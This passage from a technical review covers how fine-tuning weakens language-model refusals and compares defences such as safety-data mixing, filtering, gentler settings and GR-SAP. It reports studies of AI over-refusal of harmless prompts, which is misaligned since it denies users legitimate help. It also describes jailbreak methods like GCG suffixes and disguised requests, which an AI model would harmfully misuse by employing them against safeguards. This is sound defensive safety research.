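| 5,000 least similar to the task | 39.7% | 17.3% | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

Dissimilar safety data held up better in all twelve comparisons that Hsiung and colleagues made with this model and harmless task data, including some with only 1,000 refusals and some with another defense. The gaps ranged from 2 to 10 points. The consistency matters because a gap of 5 points is only 15 requests out of 300, which proves little alone.

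They attribute this to similar data activating the same internal pathways, so that training on the task changes the weights that refusals depend on. The evidence for this mechanism is thin. It comes from models trained on openly harmful examples, where the models with similar safety data became harmful slightly faster. He and colleagues' results on GSM8K also show that similarity between hidden states can be a poor predictor of what training will do.

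In the table, mixing safety examples into fine-tuning lowered harmfulness more than choosing the original safety data by similarity did. Without mixing, choosing the refusals least similar to the fine-tuning task instead of the most similar ones lowered it by 3 to 5 points. Mixing in 3% safety examples lowered it by 11 to 22 points on Alpaca and by 27 to 35 on SAMSum, and the quality of the SAMSum summaries changed by less than one point. Using all the refusals in the original training helped more than selecting among them when no safety examples were mixed in later, but with the 3% added, the 5,000 least similar refusals did somewhat better than the full set. Developers rarely know what users will fine-tune on, so Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering several models could steer each customer to the one whose safety data least resemble their task.

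### Gentler training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca while varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients are combined into each weight update. As in Qi and colleagues' runs, lower learning rates and larger effective batches preserved more refusals. To check that these models had not simply learned less, the researchers trained them for longer and compared answer quality on MT-Bench.

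They compared the best settings with two other methods, mixing in safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of AdvBench answers without a stock refusal phrase.

| Fine-tuning method | ASR after Dolly | MT-Bench after Dolly | ASR after Alpaca | MT-Bench after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
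| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

After fine-tuning on Dolly, the results with better training settings and with safety examples differ by only one successful attack out of 520 requests. Kim and colleagues don't report a run that combines the two, so it is unclear how much safety examples would add to better settings. A third approach, which adjusts each update so that it doesn't conflict with the safety examples, reduced the ASR after Dolly to 0.6% but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.81.

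Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the original model's weights. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while general answer quality declined only slowly. This would explain why large, unsteady updates can destroy refusals while the model still seems to work well.

But AdvBench is an easy test, and a model with a rate near 5% on it can still be considerably damaged. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, the same model's rate was 5.2% on AdvBench but 16.1% on their own, broader test. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests. The best settings lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak from 57.5% to 48.9%, and weight averaging lowered it to 37.3%. Kim and colleagues don't give the original model's rate, so some of these failures may predate the fine-tuning.

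Even the best settings left more damage in other models. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B's ASR on AdvBench was 63.5% with default settings and 13.3% with the best ones, and Microsoft's Phi-3 had 49.0% and 18.3%. Weight averaging did better, at 3.1% and 1.5%, but the published formula doesn't explain why. With the recommended value, the original weights' share of the average shrinks to a quarter at every step and is negligible after ten steps. The protection must come from something else, perhaps a detail of the implementation.

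Kim and colleagues' results also show that the data matter. When they trained Llama-2 on samples from ORCA, another collection of ordinary instructions, the ASR stayed at or below 0.2%. ORCA was also the dataset most similar to a public safety dataset, so this result seems to contradict Hsiung and colleagues. But the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too low to show whether it does.

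Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits for two kinds of fine-tuning designed to protect safety. The limits depend on how similar the datasets are and on how sharply the safety loss rises as the weights move away from the aligned model. On this account, good settings can avoid unnecessary damage, but fine-tuning on some tasks will still weaken safety somewhat.

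### Removing examples instead of adding them

A realistic filter has to keep most of the data. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest compliance scores and trained on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

| Model and data | Original model | Trained on all 10,000 | Trained on the remaining 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
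| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |

This report omits the paper's Dolly results for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 because they contain identical rows, probably a copying error. Filtering almost fully protected Llama-3 on Alpaca, where there was little damage even without it. In the other three cases, it removed between half and two thirds of the increase in harmful answers. The models still answered harmful requests two to four times as often as before fine-tuning, so the damage evidently doesn't come only from the worst fifth of the data. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the filtered data learned their tasks as well as models trained on the full data.

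Reddy and colleagues did measure general skills, and they used a much larger dataset, Tulu 3. To make gradient scoring practical, they compressed the gradients and computed them only for the last four layers of a small Qwen model. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe answers, then trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on the rest, with three random seeds each.

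The main safety test, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Filtering reduced its success rate from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo, and most skills changed little. Removing a random 20% of the examples did not help. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, filtering reduced the rate from 11.7% to 7.0%, but random removal also reduced it, to 9.7%.

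Removing more data eventually made the attack more successful. On the small Llama model, it succeeded 33.7% of the time with 10% of the data removed, 30.3% with 20% and 39.0% with 40%, which was slightly worse than with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think a filter that removes too much starts to discard examples that support safety. Their filter had already removed about 40% of two collections that contain refusals of harmful requests. It compares examples only with unsafe answers, without the subtraction that He and colleagues found necessary, so a refusal can score high because its topic is harmful. A filter that kept the refusals might do better, and would in effect combine filtering with safety examples.

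Filtering is least useful when the risky examples are the ones that teach the task. He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 GSM8K math problems, chosen either at random or for having the lowest gradient scores. The attack success rate was 41.0% with the random problems and 19.4% with the low-scoring ones. But accuracy, which was 18.4% before training, rose to 21.0% with the random problems and only to 19.2% with the low-scoring ones. The safer selection may have given up most of the improvement, though the gains are too small to measure the trade-off precisely. For someone who needs the math data, gentler training settings are worth trying first, since they only add some training time. If they still leave too much damage, adding safety examples has an advantage over filtering because it keeps all the task data.

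## A few hundred refusals added to Alpaca

A common choice is to make safety examples 3 to 5% of the training data. This figure comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a few hundred examples made models much safer. The models started with no safety training, so the figure applies to teaching a model to refuse, although later papers often cite it as the amount for preserving existing refusals.

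### How the researchers made the mixtures

Bianchi and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction, so a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. Many responses in the original dataset did not refuse, so GPT-3.5 also wrote new, safe responses, usually refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

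They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 randomly chosen instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then used LoRA to train three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, for four passes over the data. In LLaMA 7B, the matrices that LoRA added held about 2.1 million numbers, or 0.03% of the model's size. Each batch had 128 examples. About half of the batches contained no safety examples when the data included 100 of them, compared with about 4% when it included 500.

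The table shows each number of safety examples as a mixing ratio and gives LLaMA 7B's results on two of the tests of general ability. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The AlpacaEval figure is the share of the model's answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | BoolQ accuracy | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.2% | 30.2% |
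| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1% | 33.0% |

General ability held up at every number of safety examples tested. But BoolQ only compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so a model that had started to refuse ordinary requests could still score well on it.

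To measure harm, the researchers trained a small model to predict human ratings of harmfulness from 0 to 4. They also read the responses that LLaMA 7B, trained without safety examples, gave to 50 malicious instructions, and found 44 unsafe. The harm scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce them substantially. The two other models followed a similar pattern.

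The paper's abstract gives the proportion as "just 3% safety examples", which is between the mixtures with 500 and 1,000 safety examples. Other papers cite the study as using about 5%, which matches the mixture with 1,000.

### Where more examples stop helping

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with finer steps. They mixed Bianchi's examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama-2-7B, apparently the base version, for three passes with LoRA. The table shows averages for randomly chosen safety examples. The harm score comes from Bianchi's rating model. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful prompts, and covers only the prompts modified to get around refusals.

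| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | Harm score (0 to 4) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Most of the improvement came within the first 350 examples, and going from 500 to 1,000 lowered the attack success rate by less than 2 percentage points. For a base model trained on this much Alpaca data, it is reasonable to stop adding safety examples once they make up 3% of the training data.

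The choice of examples mattered mainly when few were added. Bianchi's dataset also contains some harmless requests and some harmful ones with cautious answers. When Pham and colleagues used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm, 150 examples gave an ASR of 20.4% instead of 27.4%, and 1,000 examples gave 6.3% instead of 7.1%.

The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on the original red-team questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the models complied with malicious instructions more often. A half-and-half mixture worked about as well as instructions alone. The models trained only on questions may have done worse because Alpaca consists largely of instructions with compliant answers, so a model that sees refusals only after questions can partly learn to refuse questions and obey instructions.

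The phrasing of a test prompt can also hide unsafe behavior. Even the model trained without safety examples usually answered safely when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would still write an argument for the same claim when told to.

### A teaching dose cited for preserving safety

A 2024 survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, presents safety examples as the natural remedy for the damage that fine-tuning does to aligned models, and cites Bianchi's study as verification. Pham and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that a few examples "can preserve alignment", and Hsiung and colleagues based their 3% mixtures for aligned models on it. However, Bianchi's group fine-tuned models that had not been aligned, so their study did not test whether safety examples preserve alignment.

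Preserving refusals could well take fewer examples than teaching them. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and its aligned version on the same Alpaca data and the same 100 random safety examples. The base model's harm score was 1.80, and the aligned model's was 0.83. They don't report either model's score without safety examples, so it is unclear how much of the aligned model's advantage came from the examples and how much came from earlier safety training that survived the fine-tuning.

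However, 1,000 of Bianchi's examples only partly protected GPT-3.5 in Qi and colleagues' test, although it was an aligned model. They made up only 2% of that mixture, and the model was trained on each one once, whereas Bianchi's models could be trained on each up to four times. Some later work on aligned models uses a larger share or number of safety examples. Fang and colleagues mix in 10% by default. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried 100 to 2,500 of Bianchi's examples and chose 2,500 as the safest.

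### When a model refuses too much

More refusals in the training data also made the models refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, including questions about where to shoot a photo and how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly refused more than half of them. The exact rate is uncertain with so few prompts, but over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, and Pham and colleagues saw the same trend. Adding more than about 500 examples therefore improves safety little and risks making the model less helpful.

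Over-refusal persists in newer models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models refused more than a fifth of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues' explanation, like He and colleagues' scores, relies on the similarity between gradients. In small sets of prompts, Lu and colleagues found that the gradients for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed highly similar throughout training. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a request to describe a hurricane rose to about 10% for part of the training.

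### Adding harmless look-alikes

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models refused too much because the training data had too few harmless prompts that sound harmful. The obvious remedy is to add such prompts, paired with helpful answers.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two aligned Llama models. They sampled 64 answers from each model to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and kept the requests that produced both harmful and safe answers. They then trained each model on the half of these requests that most often produced harmful answers, using one of the model's own safe answers to each request as the target. In a second run, they alternated the same examples, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, also paired with the model's own answers. The table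 gives the ASR on WildJailbreak and the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Training data | ASR | Refused, jailbreak style | Refused, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | One-to-one mixture | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original model | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
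| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One-to-one mixture | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

For the larger model, the look-alikes removed more than half of the increase in false refusals on jailbreak-style prompts but undid about a third of the improvement in ASR. For the smaller model, they removed just under a third of the increase and undid an eighth of the improvement. Both models still refused far more harmless prompts than before. Using a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half reduced false refusals on jailbreak-style prompts further, to 30.0% for the larger model, but raised its ASR to 7.9%.

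These runs contained no task data, so they don't show how many look-alikes a user should mix into a real task. They do matter for reading a mixing ratio, because look-alikes count as safety examples but aren't refusals. If half of the safety examples are look-alikes, as in Alssum and colleagues' data, a mixture with 5% safety examples contains only 2.5% refusals, about the same share as Bianchi's mixture with 500 refusals.

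Harmless look-alikes seem to work best when they closely match the harmful prompts in the same training data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They then took versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B whose refusals had already been removed, and trained them on the harmful prompts plus either 248 look-alikes or about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

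The Llama model refused 59.2% of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, a machine-written test for over-refusal, when trained with the look-alikes, and 99.9% when trained with Alpaca. Its ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 85.7% before training to 8.0% with the look-alikes and 1.4% with Alpaca. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the look-alikes, because the Alpaca run went unusually badly, and that model refused 96% of grade-school math problems. The loss weights refusals separately from their number, and too high a weight may have caused this.

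When GPT-4o rewrote the look-alikes in a way that could drop one detail of the original prompt, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while the ASR fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Reducing false refusals can also raise the ASR more than it did in these runs. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, replacing Alpaca with the look-alikes raised the ASR on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%.

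Lu and colleagues got weaker results from look-alikes in the mixture and tried using them before the usual training on Alpaca and refusals. They trained roughly the first half of the model's layers to make the hidden states of harmful prompts and look-alikes more distinct. This table shows the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Base model | Alpaca and refusals | Look-alikes added to the mixture | Look-alikes used in the earlier stage |
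|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

For the two larger models, safety on harmful prompts differed by at most 2 points among the three methods. But the earlier stage lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of the version trained on the plain mixture only 46% of the time.

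Adding look-alikes to the mixture helped only one of the three models on this test, possibly because there were too few of them. They came from XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so the 1,000 refusals outnumbered them by at least four to one, whereas Gupta's group used equal numbers. Lu and colleagues did not try an equal mixture, which would be simpler than a separate training stage and might avoid its drawbacks.

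## Original, public and self-generated safety data compared

Users who lack a model's original safety data can mix in a public safety dataset or have the model write safety examples itself. Fang and colleagues compared these options to test GR-SAP, their method for generating the examples. Public datasets gave mixed results, and one made most models far less safe. The self-generated data worked well, mainly because it included corrections of the model's own unsafe answers.

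### How GR-SAP produces safety examples

GR-SAP starts from a list of 38 topics, such as theft, cybercrime and copyright. For each topic, it sends the model a message claiming that the model has refused a specific request and asking it to repeat that request. It also supplies the start of the reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so the model continues by inventing a request. Language models memorize some of their training data, so these requests may resemble the ones in the original safety training. With 512 attempts per topic, this produces 19,456 requests.

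Three filters then remove poor requests. The first uses a small language model to measure how predictable each request is, and drops the most and least predictable 5%. The second removes near-duplicates, and the third removes requests that have little to do with their topic.

The model answers the requests as if a user had sent them. WildGuard, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, flags the unsafe answers, which are usually fewer than 10% of the total. GR-SAP sends each flagged request back to the model with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse, then replaces the unsafe answer with the resulting refusal. When GR-SAP draws examples for the training mixture, it takes half from these corrected cases if there are enough. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

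### Results for four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: two sets of math problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. Safety examples made up 10% of each mixture. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so about 717 safety examples replaced math problems in the GSM8K runs. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of what Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. This lower rate may explain why fine-tuning without safety data did fairly little damage to safety.

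The table shows the average harmful score, which is the share of answers that WildGuard judged unsafe across four sets of test requests. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over the five tasks, with three runs each. Aegis is a public dataset made for training guard models, and BeaverTails is a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. The researchers used only the answers labeled safe.

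| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | – | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | – | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | – | 13.68% |

Self-generated data can be compared with the original safety data only for OLMo 2, where the two are about equal. The difference of 0.10 points is no larger than the variation between runs. But this is a weak test of whether self-generated data can replace the original, because fine-tuning had raised OLMo 2's harmful score by only 0.35 points. The model was also unusually well prepared for the test, because its safety data came partly from WildGuard and WildJailbreak, which supplied two of the four test sets.

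GR-SAP did clearly better than Aegis on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the two differed by about a point, which is less than the variation of about 3 points between runs with Aegis.

Adding GR-SAP's data changed task accuracy by less than one point in most cases. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions, with large differences between runs.

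### Why answers labeled safe can do harm

BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe, probably because of how Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced and labeled its answers. They collected provocative questions and had Alpaca-7B answer them, although this model was poorly aligned in their own tests. They also sampled at a high temperature of 1.5, which makes answers more varied but also more erratic.

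Annotators labeled a question and answer safe if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A refusal could meet this standard, but so could a vague, irrelevant or harmlessly helpful answer. The annotators agreed on the label about 82% of the time. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined a subset of the labels against a written safety policy. Most of the disagreements came from differences in what counts as safe. A smaller share involved answers that began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful instructions.

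In one BeaverTails example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The answer labeled safe talks about a friend who enjoys eating bugs. It contains no dangerous instructions, but an aligned model would already refuse this request, so training on the answer teaches the model to stop refusing.

To test whether better answers would help, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace the unsafe answers in about 3,000 BeaverTails examples with refusals. When mixed into Alpaca, the rewritten examples gave a lower ASR than BeaverTails' own safe pairs at every sample size. The requests in both sets came from the same collection, so the improvement probably came from the answers. The rewriting cost about $0.70.

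Fine-tuning on answers from a safer model can also weaken refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three aligned models on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. But after training on its answers, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was within the variation between runs.

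A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing. Removing the boundary answers reduced the damage or made the models safer than before. A strong model may be able to discuss such subjects safely, but a smaller model trained on its answers may mostly learn to engage with them. These runs contained no task data and used a high learning rate, so they don't show how much damage a small share of boundary answers would do in a mixture with task data.

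### Correcting the model's own mistakes

Fang and colleagues tested each stage of GR-SAP on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The table shows the average harmful score after fine-tuning with data from each stage.

| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Raw self-generated examples | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| After filtering the requests | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Filtered, unsafe answers dropped | 0.55% | 4.99% |
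| Filtered, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For Llama 3, the raw examples were barely better than no safety data, and filtering the requests made no clear difference. Dropping the unsafe answers helped a little, but nearly all the improvement came from rewriting them as refusals. OLMo 2 gained much less from rewriting, presumably because it had produced few unsafe answers to correct.

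The model's own answers mostly counteract the drift from the task data, while corrected examples teach the model to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. This additional safety training left Llama 3 with a much lower harmful score than it had before fine-tuning.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewriting. GR-SAP also samples the corrected cases far more often than they occur in the raw data, so some of the gain may come from giving more weight to difficult requests. WildGuard both selected the answers to correct and scored the final models, which could favor GR-SAP by training the models to meet WildGuard's particular standards. Fang and colleagues found similar patterns with WildGuard and Llama Guard, but compared them only on the models before fine-tuning.

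The paper also reports no test of over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. It gives Llama 3's agreement to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as an example of an answer that needs correcting. Many users would consider that request legitimate, and a model trained to refuse it might also refuse other fiction.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, so they had the model write its own refusals to about 40,000 prompts. On the first attempt, it failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of them. The researchers retried these prompts with stronger instructions rather than dropping them, which left only 0.20% without a refusal.

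They then trained the model on the refusals alone. The average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. This is an extreme case because the training included no task data or harmless requests, but GR-SAP's results don't rule out a milder version.

Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reduces over-refusal, and López-Ávila and colleagues found that the source of those answers also matters. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on answers from an outside dataset, and 5.2% when trained on its own. The two sets of answers were not perfectly matched, so the source may not explain the whole difference. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on written safe answers reduced harm more than training the model to match stored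 output scores, but also caused more over-refusal.

### Choosing examples from public datasets

The group behind DataShield, which filters risky examples out of task data, later used a similar score to choose safety examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, look for requests where the dataset's answer is a clearer refusal than the one the model would give:

score = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

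An answer's refusal score is based on the model's hidden state at the end of the answer. It equals that state's similarity to the average state for 100 refusals minus its similarity to the average for 100 compliant answers, averaged over all layers. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer, which contained harmful suggestions, scored −0.10. The difference of 0.24 put this example near the top of the ranking. For the answer about eating bugs, the difference was −0.27 because the model itself would have refused.

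They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. The rows marked "balanced refusals" use Pham and colleagues' method of choosing refusals evenly across categories of harm.

| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
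|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.04% | 5.65% | 32.90% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

BeaverTails again made the models less safe, this time with a different judge and a tenth of the earlier mixing ratio. Mixing about 72 randomly chosen examples with 7,168 math problems raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 31.0% to 67.7%.

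DataRx also considers only refusals of harmful requests, which probably explains much of its advantage over random selection. On Llama 3, choosing balanced refusals from BeaverTails removed 31 points, compared with 46 for DataRx. With Aegis, balanced refusals came within 3 points of DataRx on every model. A user with a reasonably good dataset could get most of the benefit by keeping only the clear refusals.

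The choice of requests also matters. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful Aegis requests into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. For all three models, training on the unsafely answered requests gave a lower ASR than training on the refused ones. This suggests that examples help more when they correct the model's mistakes, and it is cleaner evidence than Fang and colleagues' comparison because the target answer was always the same.

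Having the model rewrite a dataset's answers in its own words had mixed effects. On Llama 3, this reduced the attack success rate from 59.23% to 21.50% with BeaverTails but raised it from 7.50% to 12.22% with Aegis. Rewriting can repair bad answers, but it may also weaken good refusals if the model isn't inclined to refuse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses rewriting for a different purpose, to protect a model's reasoning ability during safety training.

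Zhang and colleagues also tested GR-SAP's data. With randomly selected examples, the ASR was 11.99% for Llama 3, 9.97% for Qwen2.5 and 53.67% for Mistral. These rates were lower than with no safety data, but Aegis gave lower rates on Llama 3 and Mistral. Choosing GR-SAP examples with DataRx lowered the rates to 3.40%, 4.73% and 50.33%. Corrected answers are a small part of GR-SAP's data, so a random sample would probably contain few of them, whereas DataRx tends to select requests that the model had answered unsafely. This could explain why GR-SAP looked weaker here than in Fang and colleagues' tests, though Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate 100 times higher and a mixing ratio ten times lower.

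### What the mathematical bound predicts

Fang and colleagues support GR-SAP with a theorem from Chen and colleagues. It concerns the safety gap, which is how much higher the fine-tuned model's loss on the original safety data is than the lowest possible loss. In simplified form, the theorem gives this limit:

safety gap ≤ 2C/λ + mismatch in requests + mismatch in answers

λ is again the weight of the safety loss, and C is the largest loss a single answer can have. The mismatch terms measure how much the substitute safety data differ from the original data.

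The first term, 2C/λ, relies on the assumption that training finds the model with the lowest total loss. One possible model reproduces the substitute safety answers perfectly, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than that model's. If the trained model has a higher safety loss, its task loss must be lower by at least λ times the excess. The two task losses can differ by at most 2C, so the excess safety loss is at most 2C/λ.

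Raising λ lowers this limit, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch terms. To illustrate the effect of mismatch, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on ORCA, a dataset of ordinary instructions that stood in for safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks while mixing in one of two substitutes for ORCA. Both substitutes had the same requests, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older model wrote them in the other. As expected, the GPT-4 answers preserved the original behavior better, since GPT-4 had also written ORCA's answers. The experiment measured loss on ordinary instructions and did not test refusals.

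The limit is too loose to help choose a mixing ratio. If no answer can have a loss above C, the safety gap can't exceed C either, but at a ratio of 0.1, λ is 0.11 and the first term is 18C. The first term falls below C only when λ is greater than 2, which means safety examples make up more than two thirds of the data.

The theorem also fits GR-SAP's results poorly. Fang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is small because the model's own answers resemble its safety training. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, OLMo 2's generated requests scored 0.46 against the original ones, and its requests and answers together scored 0.65. Public datasets averaged 0.29 and 0.24 on the same two measures, so GR-SAP came closer to the original data but still differed from it considerably. Llama 3 also gained almost nothing from its unedited answers, which are the kind the theorem describes. It gained a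 great deal from corrected answers, which deliberately differ from what the model would have written.

### Why more safety data can increase harm

In Fang and colleagues' tests, harm often fell as the mixing ratio rose to 0.1, then increased as the ratio approached 0.3. Between those two ratios, Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after fine-tuning on the other math set. Over the same range, the first term of the theorem's limit falls from 18C to 4.7C.

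This doesn't contradict the theorem, because harm can rise while staying below a loose upper limit. The theorem also concerns the loss on safety data and assumes training finds the best possible model, whereas the experiments counted harmful answers after limited training.

Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data introduces noise that makes it harder for the model to distinguish what to refuse. A shortage of corrected examples could produce the same pattern. With 7,168 training examples, a ratio of 0.1 requires about 358 corrected answers, and a ratio of 0.3 requires about 1,075. GR-SAP starts with 19,456 requests, removes many of them, and usually finds unsafe answers to fewer than 10%. If only 400 corrected answers were available, there would be enough to make up half of the safety data at the lower ratio but only 19% at the higher one. The rest would be answers the model already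 gives, including cautious but helpful answers to borderline requests, which might encourage it to comply with WildJailbreak's disguised prompts.

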